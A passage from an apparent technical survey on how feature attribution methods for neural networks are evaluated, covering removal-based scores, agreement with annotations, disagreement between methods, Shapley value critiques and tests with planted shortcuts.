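ROAR tests a different network from the one that the attribution describes. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a scanner mark, and a correct map highlights the mark. Once the mark is removed, a retrained network can learn to diagnose from the lungs instead, so accuracy hardly drops and the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the networks differ, but argued that a large drop is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative. That seems right, but we can conclude much less from the absence of a drop. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as indicating which features are important in the dataset more than how a particular model works.

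The shape of the removed region can also reveal the correct answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A sensible attribution highlights the object, so ROAR removes it, but a retrained network can still use the position of the hole to answer correctly. They also trained a network on only the masks for the CIFAR-10 photographs, which show which pixels were removed but none of the colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Random masks contain no information about the class, which may partly explain why random removal beat the gradient methods in ROAR.

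When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, changing the order of removal could also reverse the results. Rong and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad ranked worst of four variants when they removed the most important pixels first, and best when they removed the least important pixels first. Across eight methods, the rankings from the two orders had a correlation of about zero.

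Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes removed pixels harder to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones. With ROAD, the correlation between the two orders rose to about 0.6. Results with and without retraining now also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, so they dropped the retraining. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

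ROAD is still biased towards blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each photograph in a set of bird pictures in two ways, neither of which used the network. Removing scattered random pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle left it with 28%. The retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from the pixels around them, but a rectangle may cover the whole bird.

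Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several attribution methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it adds no information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect for its own method, which caught up with Grad-CAM on ROAR after smoothing. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad remove compact regions, so some of their large lead may come from the shape of their masks.

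### Agreement with human annotations

Another way to score a map is to compare it with what people marked as important. In the pointing game, annotators draw a box around each object, and the map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the box. Once the boxes exist, scoring takes little compute, and it requires no altered images.

However, the network may not use the object. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that labels a photograph "car" partly because it shows a road. A map that correctly highlights the road loses a point because the road is outside the box around the car, while a map that wrongly highlights the car gains one. The score measures plausibility, which is how closely the map matches a person's idea of the evidence. The score can support a claim of faithfulness only if researchers have separately established that the network relies on the marked region, as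 in tests where they plant a shortcut themselves.

### Measures that disagree

In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), deletion and insertion scores ranked the methods differently, which suggests that not all these scores measure faithfulness. On ImageNet, LRP and DeepLIFT had the best deletion score (0.014) but close to the worst insertion score (0.28). RISE had the best insertion score (0.50) but a worse deletion score (0.044).

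*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that this is because insertion starts from an almost empty image, so a map that spreads its high scores widely adds useful context early, while deletion favours sharp maps that pinpoint the most critical spots. The paper prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts with images unlike those the network was trained on.

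Tomsett and colleagues studied such inconsistencies on one CIFAR-10 network. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector by removing up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels. When they removed the most important pixels first, gradient times input scored best if they filled the pixels with the average colour, and SHAP scored best if they used random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, the order reversed, and the edge detector, which doesn't use the network, was among the best.

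The proposed explanation is that edge detectors give low scores to large areas of even colour, and filling these with the average colour destroys little information. Filling the pixels along an edge changes the edge's contrast but doesn't remove the edge.

The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with a statistic that is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 with the edge detector excluded. A method with a good average score may therefore be a poor choice for a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues caution that they tested a single network and showed only that such measures *can* be unreliable. But Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible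 conclusions about which method is most faithful.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Researchers obtained most of these results on convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. In August 2026, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks with the same 1,000 photographs. One network was convolutional (ResNet-50) and the other seven were transformers or hybrids. These are some of the pointing-game scores:

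| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The boxes were so large that a random point scored 0.61. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ were among the best methods on ResNet-50 but fell below this level on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. Nishankar and colleagues think this attention spreads information so evenly over the image that Grad-CAM's coarse grid no longer shows where things are. The methods' rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 across all pairs of networks, and only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. This shows that rankings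 differ between designs, but the test included only one convolutional network, so others may not behave like ResNet-50.

Nishankar and colleagues also used a stricter score, the share of each map's total attribution that lay inside the exact outline of the object. A random map would get 0.18, and no method they tested this way exceeded 0.60 on any network. Grad-CAM got 0.51 on Swin-B, compared with 1.00 on the earlier score, and VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Both scores still measure agreement with human annotations.

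To measure faithfulness, the researchers masked random groups of pixels and calculated the correlation between each group's total score and the change in output. The average correlations all lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.57). These results probably reflect the settings more than the methods. Each correlation used only 20 masks, and each mask covered 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the observed correlations varied between images by a similar amount, 0.22 to 0.25. The researchers also took the absolute value of every map, which removes the distinction between pixels that raise the output and pixels that lower it. They limit their conclusion to this standard set-up.

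### Training maps to get a good score

In October 2026, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, went a step further and used the insertion and deletion curves as a training target. Their method, Ra-NEM, adds a second network that reads the internal signals of the network under study and produces a map in a single forward pass. Training repeats these steps:

1. Produce a map for a training image and pick a random number *k*.
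2. Keep the *k* pixels with the highest scores and replace the others with zeros, a blurred copy or random noise.
3. Run the original network on the result, and adjust the second network so that the probability of the originally predicted class goes up.

The average of that probability over all values of *k* is the area under the insertion curve. The cut between kept and replaced pixels has no useful gradient, so the researchers used a smooth approximation of it during the backward pass.

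In one comparison of attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, faithfulness was the insertion area minus the deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 over four networks, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It came first on three of the networks but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 less than RISE, which came first. Ra-NEM's lead over RISE also depended on what replaced the missing pixels: on one network, it was 0.20 with zeros but only 0.06 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

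Training a method on insertion and deletion scores is the obvious choice if faithfulness is defined as a high insertion score and a low deletion score, but it makes the scores weaker as indirect evidence of what the network relies on. The second network may have learned which pixels raise the class score in half-blank images, and these need not be the pixels that the original network used in the intact photograph. The fall from 76.7% to 0.5% in the ROAR experiment shows how differently a network can behave on such images.

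Møller and colleagues tried to limit this risk by training with three fillers and many values of *k*. Their maps changed little when they added noise to the image and a great deal when they randomized the network's weights. These checks are useful, but neither compares a map with a known right answer. The maps also only rank inputs by importance, so the sizes of the scores do not predict how far the output will fall, which is what infidelity tests. An auditor who is shown a good deletion score should ask whether the method was trained on that score and with which filler, and should test the method on a network whose shortcut is already known.

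## Why do methods disagree, and could one method be right for every purpose?

People who use attribution methods often run several on the same prediction and get conflicting results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

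All but one of the 25 thought it pointless to compare the sizes of the scores, because each method has its own scale. They looked at which features came top, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these comparisons. We can illustrate them with the lender's linear formula. Ranking the features by weight, ignoring signs, puts missed payments first, years at address second and income third. Ranking them by contribution for the same applicant reverses the order. The first four measures below use the top two features of each list.

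| Measure | What it compares | Weights against contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | As above, but in the same place | 0.5 |
| Sign agreement | Share of top features in both lists with the same sign | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same place and same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | The whole order | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that come in the same order | 0 |

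Both lists are correct, so low agreement does not mean that either method is wrong.

### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on two tables of data (criminal defendants and German loan applicants), a set of news articles and a set of photographs. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The top five features overlapped more, but with only seven features in total, two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average.

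Agreement was worst for text, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same large patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7% of those that involved it. Their most common reasons were that a method had better theory or was newer, that its explanation matched their intuition, or that LIME and SHAP were the usual tools for tabular data. A match with intuition suggests that an explanation is plausible, but none of these reasons is evidence that it is faithful to the model.

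Fourteen of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven had personal rules such as picking a favourite method, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) applied LIME, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and SHAP to three networks that detect breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. Grad-CAM++ matched pathologists' annotations best, while SHAP had the best deletion and insertion scores. The maps agreed partially, with an overlap between pairs (twice the shared area, divided by the sum of the two areas) of 0.52 to 0.71, although two unrelated maps that each covered half the image would score about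 0.5. Yesil Science described the disagreement more strongly in its report on the study, *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (August 2026), writing that the tools "cannot agree on what matters most".

The study suggests showing pathologists the regions that at least two of the three most similar methods highlight. This would filter out some oddities of single methods, but several methods can miss the same thing. For example, leave-one-out would miss both scanner marks on the earlier X-ray, and so would LIME with a narrow enough closeness weight.

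Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a network so that explanation methods agree on it, with a setting that controls how much they agree. We cannot infer from agreement on the new network which method was right about the old one.

### Each method fits a different neighbourhood

Deng and colleagues reason that if only one attribution of a prediction can be faithful, disagreement proves that some methods are unfaithful. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reject the premise. They showed that eight popular methods all do the same thing, which is to replace the network *f* with a linear function *g* that imitates it on a chosen set of inputs:

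*g* = the linear function with the smallest average loss(*f*, *g*) over the neighbourhood of *x*

The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in the loss, which measures how badly *g* imitates *f*. Some compare outputs and others compare slopes.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What *g* has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Tiny random changes to the input | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random changes | Slopes |
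| Gradient × input | The input, scaled down very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The input, scaled by anything from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Occlusion | One feature masked at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Random masks, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

(The eighth is C-LIME, which adds random noise as SmoothGrad does but matches outputs.)

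Suppose a lender adds 20 points for each of an applicant's first three credit cards and subtracts 20 for each further card. An applicant with four cards gets 40 points. The gradient is −20 per card, which correctly predicts 20 points for five cards but wrongly predicts 120 for none. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero attributes +40 to the cards, or 10 per card, which correctly predicts 0 points for no cards but wrongly predicts 50 for five. No single score per card could predict the effects of both adding a fifth card and removing all four, because no straight line passes through all three values.

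Han and colleagues proved a general version, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the gap between the network and the closest linear function. That other neighbourhood may consist of inputs that nobody cares about, but the effect also appeared in a test on a network that predicted countries' life expectancy. The researchers changed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how far the prediction moved. Gradients and SmoothGrad did best when the change was to add noise, and the other methods did best when it was to set the features to zero.

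This account also fits what Krishna and colleagues observed on tabular data. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups agreed poorly with each other. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT do not fit this account.

Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method by checking whether it recovers the model when the model is linear. For continuous data, plain gradients and SmoothGrad pass because they return the weights. Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP return the weights multiplied by the inputs, so they fail unless modified. This test suits people who want to know how changing an input would change the output. Someone who asks why an applicant scored 54 points above the average needs each input's contribution, so multiplying by the inputs is correct.

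Sarpong and Commey draw the stronger conclusion that analysts can learn about the model from a disagreement only to the extent that the two methods share a baseline, a path, a way of filling in absent features and a set of masked inputs. They advise analysts to check first that both methods score the same output and the same features, then to compare those four choices, and then to measure each method's sampling error. They count a conflict as a real disagreement only if it remains after all three steps.

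The advice is sound, but the principle is slightly overstated. For the applicant with four cards, gradient times input gives −80 and Integrated Gradients gives +40. If the lender gave 10 points for every card, both methods would give +40. The disagreement therefore shows that the model's response is not linear between zero and four cards.

### The impossibility theorem

An analyst who uses one method and reports every setting might still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines whether people can use an attribution to infer how a model behaves near an input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. It proves that methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better at this than random guessing.

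Two versions of the credit-card rule show why. Lender P gives 10 points for every card, and lender Q uses the rule with the bend.

| Lender | No cards | 3 cards | 4 cards (the applicant) | 5 cards | Attribution | Effect of one more card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 30 | 40 | 50 | +40 | +10 |
| Q | 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | +40 | −20 |

Completeness requires the two attributions to be equal, because the applicant scores 40 points above the baseline in both cases and there is only one feature. Someone who sees +40 cannot tell whether another card would help.

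With more features, completeness fixes only the total of the scores. But because of linearity, if a model adds together a separate function for each feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients score each function on its own. The cards therefore still get +40 under both lenders, whatever the model does with income. Averaging over many baseline applicants does not help either, because the model could bend differently far from the applicant and still produce the same average.

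The theorem also requires a class of possible models rich enough that a model's behaviour near the applicant doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. If the analyst knew that the lender's formula was a straight line, +40 for four cards would mean 10 points per card, and a fifth card would add another 10. Bilodeau and colleagues call this requirement moderate, and neural networks easily meet it, since the slope of a ReLU network can change almost anywhere.

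A rule for turning attributions into a yes or no, such as "a positive score means that raising the feature helps", can be judged by two success rates. One is its rate on the model where it does worst among those where the right answer is yes, and the other is the same for no. With random guessing, the two rates add up to 100%. For example, a person who ignored the attribution and said yes 70% of the time would score 70% and 30%. By the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can push that sum above 100%.

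The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements. It does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete and which give the right answer about a fifth card under both lenders (though they would fail for larger changes). It concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it does not show how often an ordinary trained network misleads people. It also does not address how to divide up the difference from a baseline, which is the problem that complete methods solve.

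Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a fifth card would help, the analyst can run the model with five cards and compare the result with 40. A broader question, such as how often small changes to an applicant's details would raise the score, takes many random queries, and the number depends on how precise and certain the answer has to be. By a standard statistical bound, about 18,500 random changes are enough to bring the estimated share within one percentage point of the truth at least 95% of the time, however complicated the model is. Most attribution methods need fewer queries than this, but the direct estimate has a known margin of error.

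### Features that guarantee the prediction

The computer scientists Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to Shapley values for a different reason. In a series of 2023 papers, they argued that an explanation should identify features that guarantee the prediction. A set of features is sufficient if keeping them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

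Each minimal sufficient set is a rule. The original lender approved anyone with at least 600 points. An applicant with an income of $90,000 and one missed payment gets at least 650 points whatever the other inputs are, so the rule for that applicant is "this income and this payment record mean approval". Years at address are irrelevant to the approval, although they lowered the score by 20 points relative to the average. For the X-ray with two scanner marks, each mark alone is a sufficient set, so both count as relevant, whereas leave-one-out gives them both zero.

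*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones, and that this happens for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. The effect is easier to see in a model with a numerical output. Suppose a clinic's program rates patients' urgency. Anyone with an appointment gets 1. A patient without one gets 0 if the symptoms have cleared and 4 if they haven't. All four combinations are equally common, so the average rating is 1.5. For a patient who has an appointment and whose symptoms have cleared, the Shapley values are:

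| Order of arrival | Appointment | Symptoms cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment first | 1.5 → 1, so −0.5 | 1 → 1, so 0 |
| Symptoms first | 0.5 → 1, so +0.5 | 1.5 → 0.5, so −1 |
| Average | 0 | −0.5 |

The appointment scores zero, even though having one is enough to guarantee the rating of 1. All the attribution goes to the symptoms, which make no difference to anyone with an appointment.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to the averaging, because it counts sets of features that an explanation should leave out. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers several likely objections. Logicians have studied its definition of relevance since the 1990s, so the definition was not invented for this argument. Tests on publicly available classifiers also produced misleading rankings, so the problem is not confined to artificial functions. Using a fixed baseline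 seemed to make the problem worse in early experiments. It does not solve the problem in the clinic example either, because if the baseline is a patient with symptoms and no appointment, the appointment gets −1 and the symptoms get −2.

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) states the assumption behind the dispute, which is that a feature's score should be tightly connected to its logical relevance. A defender of Shapley values can reject this assumption because the scores divide up the difference between 1 and the average of 1.5, and the appointment lowers the expected rating in one order and raises it by the same amount in the other. That defence works only if readers know what the scores measure.

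*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* notes that other researchers have proposed combining the two approaches. One way is to let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the features in *S* guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. The appointment then has a Shapley value of 1 and the symptoms 0. An irrelevant feature always scores 0 under this definition, because adding it to a set never creates a guarantee.

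Sufficient sets have drawbacks. A set must guarantee the prediction for every possible combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur in reality. For a network that reads thousands of pixels, this may require most of the image, and finding a minimal set can take a great deal of computation. The sets also don't show how much each feature matters.

### Equally accurate models

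Even a perfect method would give different answers for different models, and training can produce many equally accurate models. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Suppose a lender has two columns for income, one from employers and one from tax records, and they always match. An applicant earns $40,000 more than the average. All four of these formulas make the same predictions:

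| Points per $1,000 | Contribution of employer column | Contribution of tax column |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × employer | +80 | 0 |
| 2 × tax | 0 | +80 |
| 1 × employer + 1 × tax | +40 | +40 |
| 3 × employer − 1 × tax | +120 | −40 |

Every row correctly describes its own model. The random numbers that a neural network's training starts from can determine which of several such solutions it reaches, so retraining on the same data may reverse the ranking of two closely related features. Averaging the attributions over many retrained networks gives a steadier result, but it describes the average of those networks rather than the one the lender uses.

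An attribution for one accurate model therefore can't show that the task requires a feature. In 2018, Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed measuring how important a feature is across all models of a given type that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If the feature is important in every such model, it probably carries information that the other features lack. A developer could do without the feature if some of these models don't rely on it, even when the current model relies on it heavily.

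## Do attributions help people find faults in a model?

Attribution methods can be useful even when they disagree, if they help people notice that a model depends on something it shouldn't. Researchers have used them to find several shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data for the wrong reason. When researchers planted shortcuts on purpose to measure how often attributions reveal them, the results were much less encouraging.

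### Shortcuts that saliency maps exposed

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small patches. Both recognised horses very accurately. But for some of the horse photographs, the LRP map for the network highlighted the horse and rider, while the map for the older classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag.

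The researchers confirmed this by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's horse score and left the network's almost unchanged. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions.)

Nobody can study thousands of maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a way to sort them:

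1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups, and show those groups to a person.

The older classifier's maps for horses fell into four groups: a horse and rider, the tag on upright photographs, the tag on wide ones, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The sorting also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square images, so the software had padded the edges of each photograph. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

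DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a type of network that other groups had reported could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. On X-rays from Spanish hospitals, the network lost half its predictive performance.

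Saliency maps for models that predict COVID-19 from chest X-rays sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these side markers between positive and negative X-rays. Markers from positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and markers from negative ones lowered them. The odds changed significantly more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. Testing on new hospitals would not expose every such shortcut. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from any hospital, so a model that relies on sex may stay accurate wherever the disease is more common in one sex.

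In both studies, the maps led researchers to suspect a fault, and tests with the edited images confirmed it. Neither study shows how many other faults the maps missed.

### Planting a fault on purpose

To measure whether attributions help people find faults in a model, researchers need models whose faults they already know. They can then compare an attribution with the right answer, which deletion scores don't allow.

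In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues took photographs of pairs of similar bird species and replaced the true labels with random ones. They then altered every photograph labelled positive by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. The bird no longer predicted the label, so a network could be accurate only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate.

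Nearly all the attribution for these networks should fall inside the altered region. SHAP came closest, averaging 69%, but a random map would have scored 40%, because the region covered 40% of the image on average. No method did well on every kind of alteration. The methods also revealed the presence of a watermark more reliably than its absence. A network can label a photograph negative because it has no watermark, but a method such as LIME can only hide parts of the image, so it cannot add the missing watermark.

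The random labels are important because without them a network may be able to do well in more than one way. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier benchmark in which the background perfectly predicted whether a photograph showed a dog or a bird. They found that a network could do well using the animal alone, the background alone or both, so a map that highlighted the animal was not necessarily wrong.

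In text, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted three kinds of shortcut:

- a single made-up word that determines the label
- a made-up word that determines the label only if a second special word is also present
- two made-up words whose order determines the label

They added them to film reviews and online comments and trained two types of network: BERT, an early transformer, and an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word. The trained networks were almost 100% accurate on texts where only the shortcut gave the label, while networks that had never seen the shortcuts scored 50%. These are the shares of planted words that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews:

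| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, word order | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM once the shortcut involved two words. The way the analyst turned gradients into scores mattered just as much. The gradient for a word is a vector with one slope for each number in the word's own vector, and the analyst has to condense it into one score. Using the gradient's vector length as the score found 99% of the single planted words in BERT, but averaging the slopes found only about 40%, probably because positive and negative slopes cancel out. Bastings and colleagues trained each network only once, so some of the smaller differences may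 be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words. Some analysts read these weights as attributions. The researchers randomly labeled a set of beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and "a" in the negative ones. The network was more than 97% accurate, which was possible only if it used the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

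*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 attribution methods on two image networks with planted faults. In each case a small picture, such as a smiley face or a strawberry, made the network give a fixed wrong answer. The paper measured how closely each method's map matched the position of the small picture in 100 photographs. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Five others, including plain gradients and LIME, beat it modestly on average. The other ten, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, did not.

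This test is strict because it compares each map with the whole area of the planted picture. If the picture covers 64 × 64 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph, a map that highlights a tenth of the picture and nothing else has a correlation of just 0.30 with the right answer, even though it would show a person immediately where to look. The test may also favour occlusion, because occlusion covers a compact square at a time and the planted picture is compact too. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to do badly on very small features, very large features and groups of features.

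They also point out that the test was easy in another way, because every photograph contained the planted picture. Someone looking for an unknown fault may not have a single image that triggers it. They therefore also tested tools that generate new images to provoke a given answer. These tools can find faults that appear nowhere in the available data, and they did better overall but still left a lot of room for improvement.

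### When nobody suspects the shortcut

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of whether attributions reveal unsuspected faults. The paper describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a network that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays, without knowing that the network relies on a hospital's tag.

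The researchers used three datasets: hand X-rays labelled by the child's stage of development, knee X-rays labelled by the severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. For each faulty model, they added one signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. To check that the model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images it had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the affected class. A model counted as faulty if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

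The researchers tested four attribution methods and compared the maps using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomization tests. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
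| Faulty model's map and the tag's position | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map and the tag's position | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty model's map and the blurred area | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Faulty and normal models' maps, no tag in the image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row suggests that the maps can confirm a suspicion that a model relies on a tag, but the second row shows that they also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. For the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag's position slightly better for normal models (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). These false alarms may occur because a tag has sharp edges, and many maps highlight edges whatever the network has learned. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) had already found that some methods were more likely than others to attribute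 importance to features that mattered less to the model.

The third row shows that the maps mostly failed to reveal the blur, even in images that contained it.

The last row covers the engineer's situation, in which none of the available images contains the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no clear warning. This is not obvious from the numbers, because by their own rule of thumb, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for the faulty and normal models. However, the engineer has no normal model to compare with, and would have to recognise the fault from a map that looks a little different from a normal one nobody has seen.

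### What people made of the maps

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge models that classified dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on a shortcut and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

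One of the other explanations, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies through example images. The other lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
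| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group without a warning rejected the faulty models. Among the groups with a warning, only the one that used TCAV did. The SmoothGrad maps helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the faulty models one point below the normal ones, while people who saw only predictions did not. But the SmoothGrad group's rating for the faulty models was 3, the middle of the scale, and a hesitant reviewer might still let the model through. TCAV is also limited, because it can test only concepts that somebody has thought of.

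The researchers advise using attributions to test a specific suspicion about a visible feature. To do this, an analyst would choose images that contain the feature and compute the attribution for the class the feature is thought to favour. An auditor who has to confirm that a model uses no shortcuts of any kind can't follow this advice.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the maps contain more information than people can see. They first criticised the similarity scores, using a toy example in which the measure for unsuspected shortcuts gave almost the same result for a perfect set of maps (0.991) as for pure noise (0.996).

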